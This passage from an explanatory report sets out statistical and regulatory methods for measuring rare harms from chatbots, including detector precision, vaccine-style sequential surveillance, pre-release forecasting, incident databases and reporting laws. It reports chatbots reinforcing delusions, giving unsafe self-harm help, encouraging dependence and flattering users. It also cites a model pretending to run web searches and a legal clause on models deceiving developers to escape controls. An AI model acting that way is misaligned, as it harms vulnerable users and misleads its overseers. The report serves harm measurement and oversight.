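A second check on the flagged cases removes many false alarms, as in Microsoft's two-stage detector. If a second detector had the same error rates and made mistakes unrelated to the first one's, it would keep 567 real cases and 100 false ones from the 10,623 flagged users. Precision would rise from 6% to 85%, while overall recall would fall to 81%. But two language models are likely to misclassify the same role-play or short story. If the second check removed only 80% of the false alarms, precision would be 22%.

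People can measure precision directly by reading a random sample of the flagged cases. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 59 real cases, which puts the total among all 10,623 flags between roughly 475 and 785. This method is far more informative than the correction based on 10,000 harmless examples, and it takes a tenth of the reading.

The 70 missed cases are harder to find because they are scattered among 989,377 unflagged users. Reviewers who checked 10,000 of these users at random would have about an even chance of finding none. If they found none, there could still be nearly 300 missed cases, by the rule of three.

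Oversampling unflagged users who scored near the cut-off improves the odds of finding missed cases. Suppose the 20,000 closest to it include 60 of the 70 missed cases, and reviewers check 5,000 of them and 5,000 of the rest. Reviewers should find about 15 cases in the first group. Each counts as 4, because they checked a quarter of the group, which gives an estimate of 60. They will usually find none in the second group, but a single case there would add about 194 to the total, so the company would still need an interval that reflects these weights.

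*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes another way to combine human and automated judgments, called PPI++. It takes the rate that people find in a random sample and adjusts it using the difference between the detector's flag rate in that sample and its flag rate in all the data. This avoids dividing by recall plus specificity minus 1, which makes the Rogan–Gladen correction unstable when the detector is weak. But at a prevalence of 0.07%, a random sample of 10,000 would contain only about seven cases.

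### Comparing two versions

A company often needs to know whether a new version is worse than the old one, which it can learn without knowing the exact prevalence. Suppose the old version causes a harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new one in 2. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the number of conversations needed with each version is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0001 + 0.0002) / (0.0002 − 0.0001)² ≈ 235,000

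The company would expect about 24 harmful conversations with the old version and 47 with the new. The number of conversations needed grows in proportion to the harm's rarity, so detecting a doubling from 1 in a million takes 23.5 million conversations per version. Smaller changes also take more conversations to detect, about 4.3 million per version for a 20% increase from 1 in 10,000.

These figures assume a perfect detector. With 90% recall and 99% specificity, the flagged share would rise only from 1.009% to 1.018%, and the company would need almost 20 million conversations per version. A two-stage detector with 81% recall and 99.99% specificity would reduce that number to about 530,000. The calculation also assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes with both versions. If the new chatbot writes more dramatic fiction, it may set off more false alarms without doing more harm.

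Repeated conversations with the same person are less informative than conversations with different people. If one distressed user accounts for 30 of the 47 harmful conversations, there is little evidence that the new version is worse for users in general.

### Watching a release day by day

A company that waits for 235,000 conversations may leave a bad version running longer than it needs to. Checking every day could catch the problem sooner, but repeated checks raise an ordinary test's false-alarm rate. If the rate is 5% for a single check, it rises to about 25% when the company checks twenty times at even intervals as data accumulate. A company that kept checking indefinitely would eventually find an "increase" in harm even if the new version were no worse than the last.

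Vaccine safety analysts solved this problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses it to check new vaccines weekly. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain how it works. At each look, analysts compare c, the number of events so far, with μ, the number expected if the product added no risk. If c is larger than μ, they calculate

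LLR = (μ − c) + c × ln(c / μ)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) measures how much better an increased risk explains the data than no increase does. It is zero when the data show no increase. The analysts declare a signal as soon as the LLR reaches a boundary they fixed before starting.

The boundary is high enough to keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period of surveillance, however often the analysts look. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) explains how to find it. A computer simulates many periods of surveillance with no added risk, for example a million, and records the highest LLR in each. The boundary is the lowest value that no more than 5% of these highest values exceed. Kulldorff and Silva calculated exact boundaries instead. For surveillance that stops at 20 expected events and needs at least three observed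 events for a signal, their boundary is 3.288.

Suppose a company releases a new version in stages. The old one had 1 confirmed harmful conversation in 10,000.

| Day | Conversations so far | Expected events | Observed events | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 2 | 4 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 4 | 8 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 60,000 | 6 | 13 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 80,000 | 8 | 17 | 3.81 |

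The observed number is at least twice the expected number every day, but the LLR crosses the boundary only on day 5. The company would then stop expanding the release and read the 17 conversations. An ordinary test would have raised the alarm on day 4, so the protection against false alarms delays the alarm by a day here.

Kulldorff and Silva's results show how the test would perform on average with these settings.

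| New version's rate of harm | Chance of a signal | Average conversations before a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | 49% | 86,500 |
| 2 times | 94% | 66,200 |
| 3 times | almost certain | 25,300 |
| 4 times | almost certain | 13,700 |

The test needs fewer conversations than the two-version comparison partly because it treats the old rate as known and checks only for an increase. Requiring three events before a signal also helps. Without that rule, the boundary would have to be higher to allow for signals from one or two early events, which would make the chance of detecting a doubling slightly lower and the average wait slightly longer.

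When the rate of harm doubles, about 15 events will typically have occurred by the time the signal appears, however rare the harm is. Rarer harms take longer to reach that number. If the old rate is 1 in a million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would get the signal in under two hours, on average, after a full release, but in nearly a week if the new version handled only 1% of traffic. A slow release therefore protects people if the company stops the release when the signal appears, but a very small first stage may end before any signal could appear.

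Harms that develop slowly take even longer to detect. Vaccine analysts count events within a set number of days after each dose, so they don't have the final count until that window closes. If a delusion takes three weeks to build, a five-day rollout can finish before the first affected users show any sign of it.

Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, applied this kind of surveillance to past records of more than 43 million vaccinated people, running the test month by month on only the data that would have been available at the time. The test signalled for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, on 30 April 2021, and for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, on 30 September 2021. Both signals came before Korean regulators acted. The test did not signal for heart attacks, or for an intestinal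 condition that the team had included because vaccines should not affect it.

A chatbot company could include a similar control, such as the rate at which users mention toothache. If those mentions also rose with the new version, the likely cause would be a change in the users or the detector. The founders of the Vaccine Safety Datalink had this problem early on. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that an older whooping cough vaccine at first appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although it was known to cause more. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, probably because data collection had improved. To prevent such a trend from distorting the comparison, a company can keep the old version running and assign users to the two versions at random.

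*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential methods assume data used in an earlier test will not change. If a company updates its detector on day 3 and rescans the first two days, which can change the earlier results, the boundary no longer guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate. The company should keep the old detector until surveillance ends, or start again.

### Forecasting harm before release

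A staged release still exposes some people to a bad version. OpenAI has tried to estimate rates of misbehaviour before release by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the team graded live conversations the same way and compared the results.

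Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the live rate. The worst forecast underestimated the rate by a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while appearing to run a search. When a rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

They did less well on the harms closest to the ones discussed here. These are the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

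| Behaviour | Forecast | Live rate | Previous model's live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Encouraging harmful dependence | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |

In all three cases, assuming no change from the previous model's rate would have given a more accurate forecast. For encouragement of dependence, the forecast was slightly below the previous model's live rate, but the new model's live rate was about two and a half times that rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which better engineering might remove. The simulation also covers only the next reply, so it leaves out anything a new model might lead a user into over the following 50 messages. In early trials, however, simulating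 several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

With about 700,000 conversations, the team could expect to find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least roughly 1 in 35,000. This assumes that the audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

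Importance sampling can reach rarer failures by making them more common and then correcting for it. In Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it. They sampled replies from that version and weighted each one by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe model

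If 10 of 500 replies are harmful, and each is 200 times less likely under the original model, the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is (10 / 200) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling, and it used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It worked for both harmful requests and sycophancy, although the sycophancy test had only 20 questions.

These rates each apply to one prompt, and a small change in wording can change them by orders of magnitude. When Angell and colleagues reworded a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, one model's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Testing a chatbot on one phrasing of a suicidal message may therefore be a poor guide to how it will respond when someone else phrases the message differently.

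*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than the researchers test. For each test prompt, they find the probability p that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest values of p on a transformed scale, where a straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

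Suppose the worst 1 in 100 prompts have a p of at least 1 in 100,000, and the worst 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 1 in 10,000. This tenfold step in rarity multiplies −ln p by 0.8, from 11.5 to 9.2. Two more tenfold steps, each multiplying it by 0.8 again, bring it to 5.9, so the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, the average error in predicting the chance of one specific harmful output was a factor of about 50, and 34% of forecasts were too low. The method also depends on test prompts resembling the ones users will send. A company can use it to learn that a bad failure is likely at scale,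 but it is too imprecise to show whether a new version has doubled the rate.

Later work found that rare replies are hard to reproduce faithfully. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew a billion replies from a small model and collected genuine examples of behaviours with probabilities from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. None of the methods they tested for producing more such examples was both computationally efficient and faithful. Altering the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do, produced strings of nonsense in one task. Methods whose samples were closer to the genuine replies also gave better estimates of the behaviour's probability.

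The benchmark mostly covered simple features such as swear words. Replies that told someone outright to kill themselves were harder to elicit, although they made up about 2 in 10,000 replies to the chosen prompt. Even explicit instructions to say this never raised the rate to 10%. Parulekar and Liu (2026) try to estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, but only for a single next word or word fragment in tiny models. Some methods they compared gave estimates of zero for events that do happen, while others tended to overestimate.

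### What each view can reach

Scanning can cover a very large number of conversations, so detector errors limit how rare a harm it can measure. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a harm that occurs in 1 in a million of them will occur 100 times a day. A detector with 99.99% specificity would add about 10,000 false alarms, and at five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours a day. OpenAI already tracks some behaviours at 4 or 5 per 100,000 replies, so routine measurement down to about 1 in 100,000 seems realistic if people check enough of the flags. For rarer harms, a company can still find cases, but a few mistakes will heavily affect its estimate of the rate.

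Reports can reveal much rarer harms. At 1 in 10 million, the same service would produce ten cases a day. If one case in a hundred led to a report, a regulator would have three reports within about a month, enough to start reading them closely, but it would still not know how often the harm occurred. For the 12 self-harm incidents from 2025 in one public database, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

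Testers can estimate a very low overall rate of harm before release by splitting it into how often a situation arises and how often the chatbot responds harmfully when it does. If 1 conversation in 10,000 involves a user with delusions, and the chatbot reinforces the delusion in 1% of those, the overall rate is 1 in a million. A tester could measure the 1% with a few thousand simulated conversations, but the 1 in 10,000 has to come from real traffic. The method works only for situations that someone has thought to simulate.

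## Whether the reports and usage figures exist

A regulator that wants to compare chatbots needs thousands of reports. To turn them into rates, it also needs to know how many people used each chatbot and for how long. In December 2026 it would struggle to get either. One support group has collected about 200 usable accounts, public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news coverage, and companies choose which usage figures to publish. Some laws now require companies to report serious harm to the authorities, but few of them would cover one user's psychiatric crisis.

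### Accounts from users and families

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, gathers accounts from people who say a chatbot has harmed their mental health, and from those close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* analyses the 237 responses submitted through the group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. After dropping duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 second-hand ones, mostly from close relatives and partners.

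Two clinicians read each account. They found delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185, and in 50 of those 102 the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The most common theme, in 47 of the 102, was a belief that the AI was conscious. More than half of the 185 accounts mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, and a sixth mentioned the loss of a job. Four second-hand accounts described a suicide. Delusions are hard to recognise from a short account, and the two clinicians agreed only 71% of the time before a third clinician settled their disagreements.

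Many harmed people are missing from this sample. Reiter points out that most people have never heard of the project. About 69% of the accounts came from North America, while three came from Asia and one from Africa. People who still believe their delusions are probably under-represented too. Loss of insight (not recognising one's beliefs as a symptom) was 38 percentage points more common in second-hand than in first-hand accounts. Only one second-hand account was about a child under 18, although minors appeared in 21 of the 71 news articles that Chung and colleagues reviewed.

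The form also affected the results. Relatives filled in a separate version that had no question about earlier mental illness. 9% of second-hand accounts mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand ones, and much of that gap may come from the missing question.

The collection is also too small for the comparisons that drug regulators make. ChatGPT accounts for 126 of the 185 reports and Character AI for 15, with eight for Gemini and seven for Claude. Suppose all 15 Character AI reports had described delusions. The number expected from its share of all reports would be

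15 × 102 / 185 ≈ 8.3

The information component, which compares observed reports with expected ones, would then have a lower limit just below 0, so there would be no signal. Delusions make up more than half of the collection, so no product can have even twice the expected number of delusion reports.

### Databases built from the news

Three public databases record AI incidents of every kind. Editors at the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository select incidents, partly from public submissions, while the OECD's monitor groups news reports into events. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three and counted 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, about two-thirds of which came only from the OECD monitor. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, news-based databases contain too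 many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms.

In the same paper's search for chatbots and self-harm, OECD monitor matches rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. This does not mean that harm rose ninefold, because one death can produce several news stories, especially if the family sues, and some matches were general stories about how chatbots respond to suicidal users. After removing duplicates and general stories, the researchers had one case from 2024 and three from 2025. Even if the risk had not changed, four cases would split at least this unevenly between two years more than 60% of the time.

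To allow for growth in chatbot use, the researchers estimated how many conversations US users had about suicide or self-harm, and how many of those went badly. They took OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users express suicidal planning or intent in a given week and applied it to all US chatbot users. They assumed that 60% of ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They also assumed that other chatbots gave undesirable answers at the same rates.

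| US figures | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Separate cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

On these estimates, chatbots harmed more people in total but became safer per conversation. The researchers give that combination only a 59% probability, with a 32% chance that the data are too weak to show whether the risk per conversation rose or fell, and a 10% chance that it rose. Even this may be too confident, because the estimates use OpenAI's figures for the whole industry. Companion apps are much smaller than ChatGPT, but they are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so their rates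 could be quite different.

Journalists are also more likely to cover cases that end in death. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles for which Chung and colleagues could record an outcome, but in only four of the 185 Human Line accounts. Lawsuits give journalists named people and documents to work from, and 42 articles mentioned a lawsuit. The main evidence was a chat log or screenshot in 34 of 61 articles, and only one article relied on a medical or police record. Only four of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation.

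### Trials and medical records

Clinical trials could provide better evidence, since researchers know who used the chatbot and can follow them up. But *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found formal monitoring of adverse events in only two of 21 studies. One, a trial of Woebot, recorded four instances of undesired behaviour and no serious harm. In the other, a trial of Therabot, staff stepped in 13 times to correct messages such as inappropriate medical advice. Five of the 21 studies excluded people with suicidal thoughts. This protected those people during the research, but it means those studies provide little evidence about how such users would fare. All 21 studies tested chatbots built for mental health, whereas most people in the Human Line accounts had used ChatGPT.

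Medical records cover people who would never join a trial or fill in a website form. Reiter describes a study by Olsen and colleagues of psychiatric notes in Denmark, from a population of 1.5 million people between September 2022 and June 2025. It found 38 cases in which chatbot use appeared to have caused harm, for example by strengthening a delusion or worsening a mania. These cases involved fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the psychiatric service's patients, but the study doesn't give a rate per chatbot user. It also misses cases in which nobody asked about chatbots or wrote down the answer.

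### Usage figures

Most published usage figures are too crude to turn reports into rates. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, and Character AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025. Dividing the Human Line reports by these figures gives 0.14 reports per million users for ChatGPT and 0.33 for Character AI. Character AI has about an eighth as many reports as ChatGPT but more than twice as many per million users.

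These rates are not comparable, however. A monthly count includes people who open an app once and never return, so the gap would be wider if both services were measured weekly. On the other hand, Character AI's rate depends on just 15 reports, and many ChatGPT users only want help with an email or a spreadsheet. A fairer comparison would use the number of people who turn to each service for company or emotional support, and the hours they spend doing so.

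OpenAI has published some estimates from its own scanning, but as of May 2026 Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini. Weekly user numbers for each model version would be especially useful, because they would help to explain why the harms in the Human Line accounts mostly began between April and September 2025. Those dates fall shortly after OpenAI's sycophantic update and an expansion of ChatGPT's memory. But ChatGPT was also gaining users, and people who filled in a form that opened in August 2025 may have been more likely to describe something recent.

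### Reporting duties in December 2026

Suppose a man spends two months discussing what he believes is a scientific discovery with ChatGPT, stops sleeping and is admitted to hospital with a delusion. Whether OpenAI must report this depends on where he lives and how the law classifies ChatGPT.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. These include incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or to serious harm to a person's health. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 if someone has died. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm, and also a psychological illness that stops someone from functioning day to day. The man's hospital admission would therefore probably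 count as a serious incident if ChatGPT were a high-risk system and if he would probably not have fallen ill without it.

However, a general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system under the Act. The high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa, 2026) criticises them for overlooking mental health. If a therapy chatbot is legally a medical device, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate rules for medical devices cover injuries.

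In July 2026 the European Union also postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 will probably have little effect before those dates. Listed systems already on the market will be exempt unless their makers substantially modify them after the deadline, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Under the same amendment, providers will send some reports to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, including reports about most high-risk systems whose provider also built the underlying model.

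Article 55 is more likely to cover ChatGPT. It applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. These providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so the man's hospital admission could qualify. But the Commission's draft guidance does not cover Article 55, and companies may disagree about when a model has led to a psychiatric illness. If he had used a companion app running on another company's model, the model's provider would have to report the incident, but it might never hear about him.

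California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four "critical safety incidents" that the law covers:

- a theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that raises catastrophic risk

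Developers must report these to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One user's delusion or suicide would not normally qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, uses the same definition.

As signed in October 2025, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services and describe its protocols, without any personal information, and the office must publish the data. The man with the delusion would be missing from the count if he never mentioned suicide, or if he did and the chatbot failed to refer him. A high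 count could therefore mean that an operator has many suicidal users or that it is good at recognising them.

According to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation*, FDA advisers who considered generative AI products for mental health called for monitoring after release, AI-specific definitions of adverse events, and a way to reach a human in a crisis. Their advice is not legally binding and does not cover general chatbots. As of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder.

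| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Would one psychiatric crisis qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the AI Office | Death, serious harm to health and some other harms | 15 days, or 10 after a death | Yes, but most general chatbots are not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay | Possibly, if the model led to serious harm |
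| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | No |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | None; routine report | Yearly from July 2027 | Only as part of a total, if the chatbot made a crisis referral |
| FDA advisers' proposals | No duty yet | None yet | None yet | No |

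A company can report only what it knows about. If the man's wife never contacts OpenAI and its detectors miss his conversations, the company never faces a reporting deadline. A duty to report therefore works best alongside scanning or an easy way for families to contact the company.

Researchers may not see the reports that companies do file. Allmendinger and colleagues note that reports about high-risk systems under the EU Act go to authorities and not to the public. They also looked for incidents in US securities filings, where companies must tell investors about important risks. They matched 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after the event, and the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of them. For example, when Gemini told a student to die in November 2024, Alphabet's filings already warned of that kind of harm. Such warnings may satisfy investors, but researchers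 cannot use them to count cases.

### Whether outsiders should get the data

Bockting and colleagues want a public register where health professionals, users and relatives can report harm from chatbots, as they can for medicines. Reiter would also require companies to report safety problems, and complains that companies treat usage data and feedback as commercial secrets. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases are not enough to find causes, because contributions are voluntary and usually leave out sensitive material, such as a model's reasoning. They want developers to keep activity logs and records of how each system was set up, and to give them to investigators on request. Their proposal is about AI agents that use tools, but an investigator would need the same records to learn why a chatbot endorsed a delusion.

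A public register would also be limited without company data. *A pragmatic classification framework* concludes that some harms, including bad responses to suicidal users, are too private or diffuse for incident reports to capture, and that measuring them requires surveys and figures from the companies. A register could still reveal new kinds of harm.

Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. Removing a man's name from his chat log does little to hide his identity if he mentions his employer, his diagnosis and the week his marriage ended. The Human Line researchers have kept the free-text accounts private for this reason, but other researchers can apply for the coded data under an agreement.

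This objection is much weaker for weekly totals by product, version and age group, which would be enough to calculate many rates. Totals can still identify someone in a very small group, and the usual remedy is to hide small counts. But for severe harm, the small counts may be the important ones. If a regulator hides every count below five, nobody outside will see that a new version has led to three hospital admissions. A reasonable compromise is to publish broad totals and let approved researchers study the rare cases in a secure system that prevents them from copying data.

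Fear of lawsuits also discourages companies from sharing data. According to Reiter, health providers may also hold back data because they fear legal trouble or damage to their reputation. A rule that reporting a case is not an admission of fault would reduce this fear without preventing families from suing.

Shared figures could also be misleading if companies count different things, as when OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. If both sent their totals to a regulator, the company with the narrower definition or the weaker detector would look safer. The regulator would need to set common definitions and test each company's detector on the same conversations. This is a good reason to agree on standards before ranking companies, but it doesn't justify keeping the data secret, because outsiders can't check a definition without seeing how it is applied.

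### What a usable report would contain

Existing report templates differ in what they cover. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template mainly identifies the product and its software version, while the OECD's has more on how people were using it. A template from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology covers technical documentation in more detail. Some fields are also ambiguous. For example, an incident's "end date" in the Commission's template could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

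A report of severe harm from a chatbot would need at least the information below. The last column shows how much of it Human Line's form for relatives collected.

| Information | Why it matters | On the relatives' form? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting, with a case number | Weighing the account and finding duplicates | Name and relationship, no case number |
| Age, country and earlier diagnoses | Comparing similar people | Age and country only |
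| Product, version, memory setting and persona | Identifying what the person used | Product only |
| Dates and hours of use | Measuring exposure | No |
| What happened to the person, and when | Classifying the event and checking the order of events | Yes |
| What the chatbot wrote, with excerpts | Separating its behaviour from the user's account of it | No |
| Medical or other records | Confirming the event | No |
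| Other possible causes, such as drugs or a bereavement | Judging the chatbot's role | No |
| Whether each date is known, estimated or unknown | Avoiding false precision | No |
| Whether the reporter had seen news of similar cases | Checking for the effects of publicity | No |

Few grieving parents could fill in all of this, and requiring it all would put many off. Letting them send a short account first and add details later would be better. Article 73 already allows companies to file an incomplete initial report to meet a deadline. With the family's permission, the regulator could then get the version, settings and hours of use from the company. The company would have to preserve these records as soon as it learned of the case, before it deleted old logs or the user closed the account.

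## Which users are being harmed

Complete reports and usage figures can still hide harm to a small group if analysts look only at the total. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the yearly rate of severe harm from 0.1% to 1% among a vulnerable 2% of users, and leaves everyone else at 0.1%. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 1% = 0.118%

The company would need about 527,000 users on each version for an 80% chance of detecting that rise. If it knew who the vulnerable users were, it would need only about 1,050 of them on each version, or 53,000 users in all. But usually nobody has labelled them, so the company has to use the same data to search for the group and to measure the harm.

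### Comparing groups

If the company does have labels, it can calculate a separate rate for each group, which is called stratifying. With 100,000 users on each version, the example looks like this:

| Users | Harmed, old version | Harmed, new version | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 vulnerable | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 98,000 others | 98 | 98 | 1 |
| All 100,000 | 100 | 118 | 1.18 |

Stratifying also separates a change in the chatbot from a change in its users. If the vulnerable share of users doubled to 4% while the harm rate stayed at 1% for them and 0.1% for everyone else, the overall rate would rise to 0.136% even though the chatbot was no more harmful to either group.

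A high rate in one group does not show that the new version harms it. People with bipolar disorder have more psychiatric emergencies than other people whichever version they use. The company needs a test for interaction, which checks whether the effect is larger in this group than elsewhere. Here the ratio of the two rate ratios is 10 / 1 = 10, and the standard error of its logarithm is

√(1/2 + 1/20 + 1/98 + 1/98) ≈ 0.76

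This gives a 95% interval of 2.3 to 44. The interval is wide because only two vulnerable users came to harm on the old version, but its lower end is still well above 1.

Analysts often skip this test and note only that a result is significant in one group and not in another. Chandler (2018), in *Increased risk for aseptic meningitis after amoxicillin or amoxicillin‐clavulanic acid in males*, gives counts that show the difference. She looked at reports of aseptic meningitis, a rare inflammation around the brain, in the World Health Organization's database and analyzed men's and women's reports separately.

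| Antibiotic | Men: observed / expected | Women: observed / expected | Men's ratio ÷ women's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin | 26 / 7 | 21 / 9 | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Amoxicillin with clavulanic acid | 18 / 7 | 6 / 9 | 3.9 (1.5 to 9.7) |

Both drugs met the threshold for a signal in men but not in women. The last column, calculated from Chandler's counts, supports a real difference between the sexes only for the combination drug, which had no signal in the database as a whole. Even that drug's interval is too narrow, because it treats the expected counts as exact and because this drug-event pair was found by searching through every drug and event. Chandler therefore looked for other evidence and found that men also make up an unusually large share of the liver injuries linked to the same drug.

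### Searching a tree of groups

A company without labels can try many ways of dividing its users, but some groups will look bad by chance. The tree-based scan statistic corrects for this. *A tree-based scan statistic for database disease surveillance* (2003) introduced it with a search through a hierarchy of occupations for those linked to deaths from silicosis, a lung disease. It works as follows:

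1. Analysts arrange the groups in a tree, with broad groups dividing into narrower ones.
2. For every branch, they compare the observed number of events with the number expected if nothing had changed, using the same log-likelihood ratio (LLR) as in sequential vaccine surveillance.
3. They note the highest LLR anywhere in the tree.
4. A computer generates thousands of imaginary datasets in which no group has any added risk, searches each one in the same way, and records its highest LLR.
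5. The analysts declare a signal only if the real highest LLR exceeds at least 95% of the imaginary ones.

Suppose a company divides conversations by four age bands, then by day or night, then by short or long. The tree has 4 + 8 + 16 = 28 groups. From the old version's record, the company expects 200 harmful conversations in a month. It finds 212, which is well within chance. These are some of the groups:

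| Group | Expected | Observed | LLR | p-value alone | p-value × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 20 | 30 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.61 |
| Under 18, night | 8 | 18 | 4.6 | 0.0016 | 0.045 |
| Under 18, night, long | 3 | 12 | 7.6 | 0.00007 | 0.002 |
| 50 and over, day, long | 5 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.032 | 0.89 |

The p-value is the chance of a count at least this high if the group had no added risk. Multiplying it by 28 (the Bonferroni correction) gives an upper limit on the corrected p-value. The simulation in step 4 is usually a little less strict because the groups overlap. Long night-time conversations with under-18s easily pass the corrected test. The other conversations with under-18s include 18 harmful ones, against 17 expected, so nearly all of the excess among under-18s comes from the long night-time conversations.

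An uncorrected search would also have flagged the daytime conversations of people over 50. If the new version were harmless and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 28 tests would produce 1.4 false alarms on average, with at least a 56% chance of one or more. A search for ten kinds of harm would produce an average of 14. The scan keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search at 5%.

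The tree can group harms instead of users. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* uses a tree whose branches range from a single diagnosis, such as a paralysed bowel, to all diseases of the digestive system. Such a tree would help when coders split similar chatbot cases among "delusion", "mania" and "religious experience", because the scan also tests the branch that contains all three.

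*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 studies of the method, most of them about vaccines or drugs. It reports that TreeScan can raise false alarms in small samples, where some groups have no expected events. Differences between users can also look like effects of the product, though one team reduced this problem by first matching people on their other characteristics.

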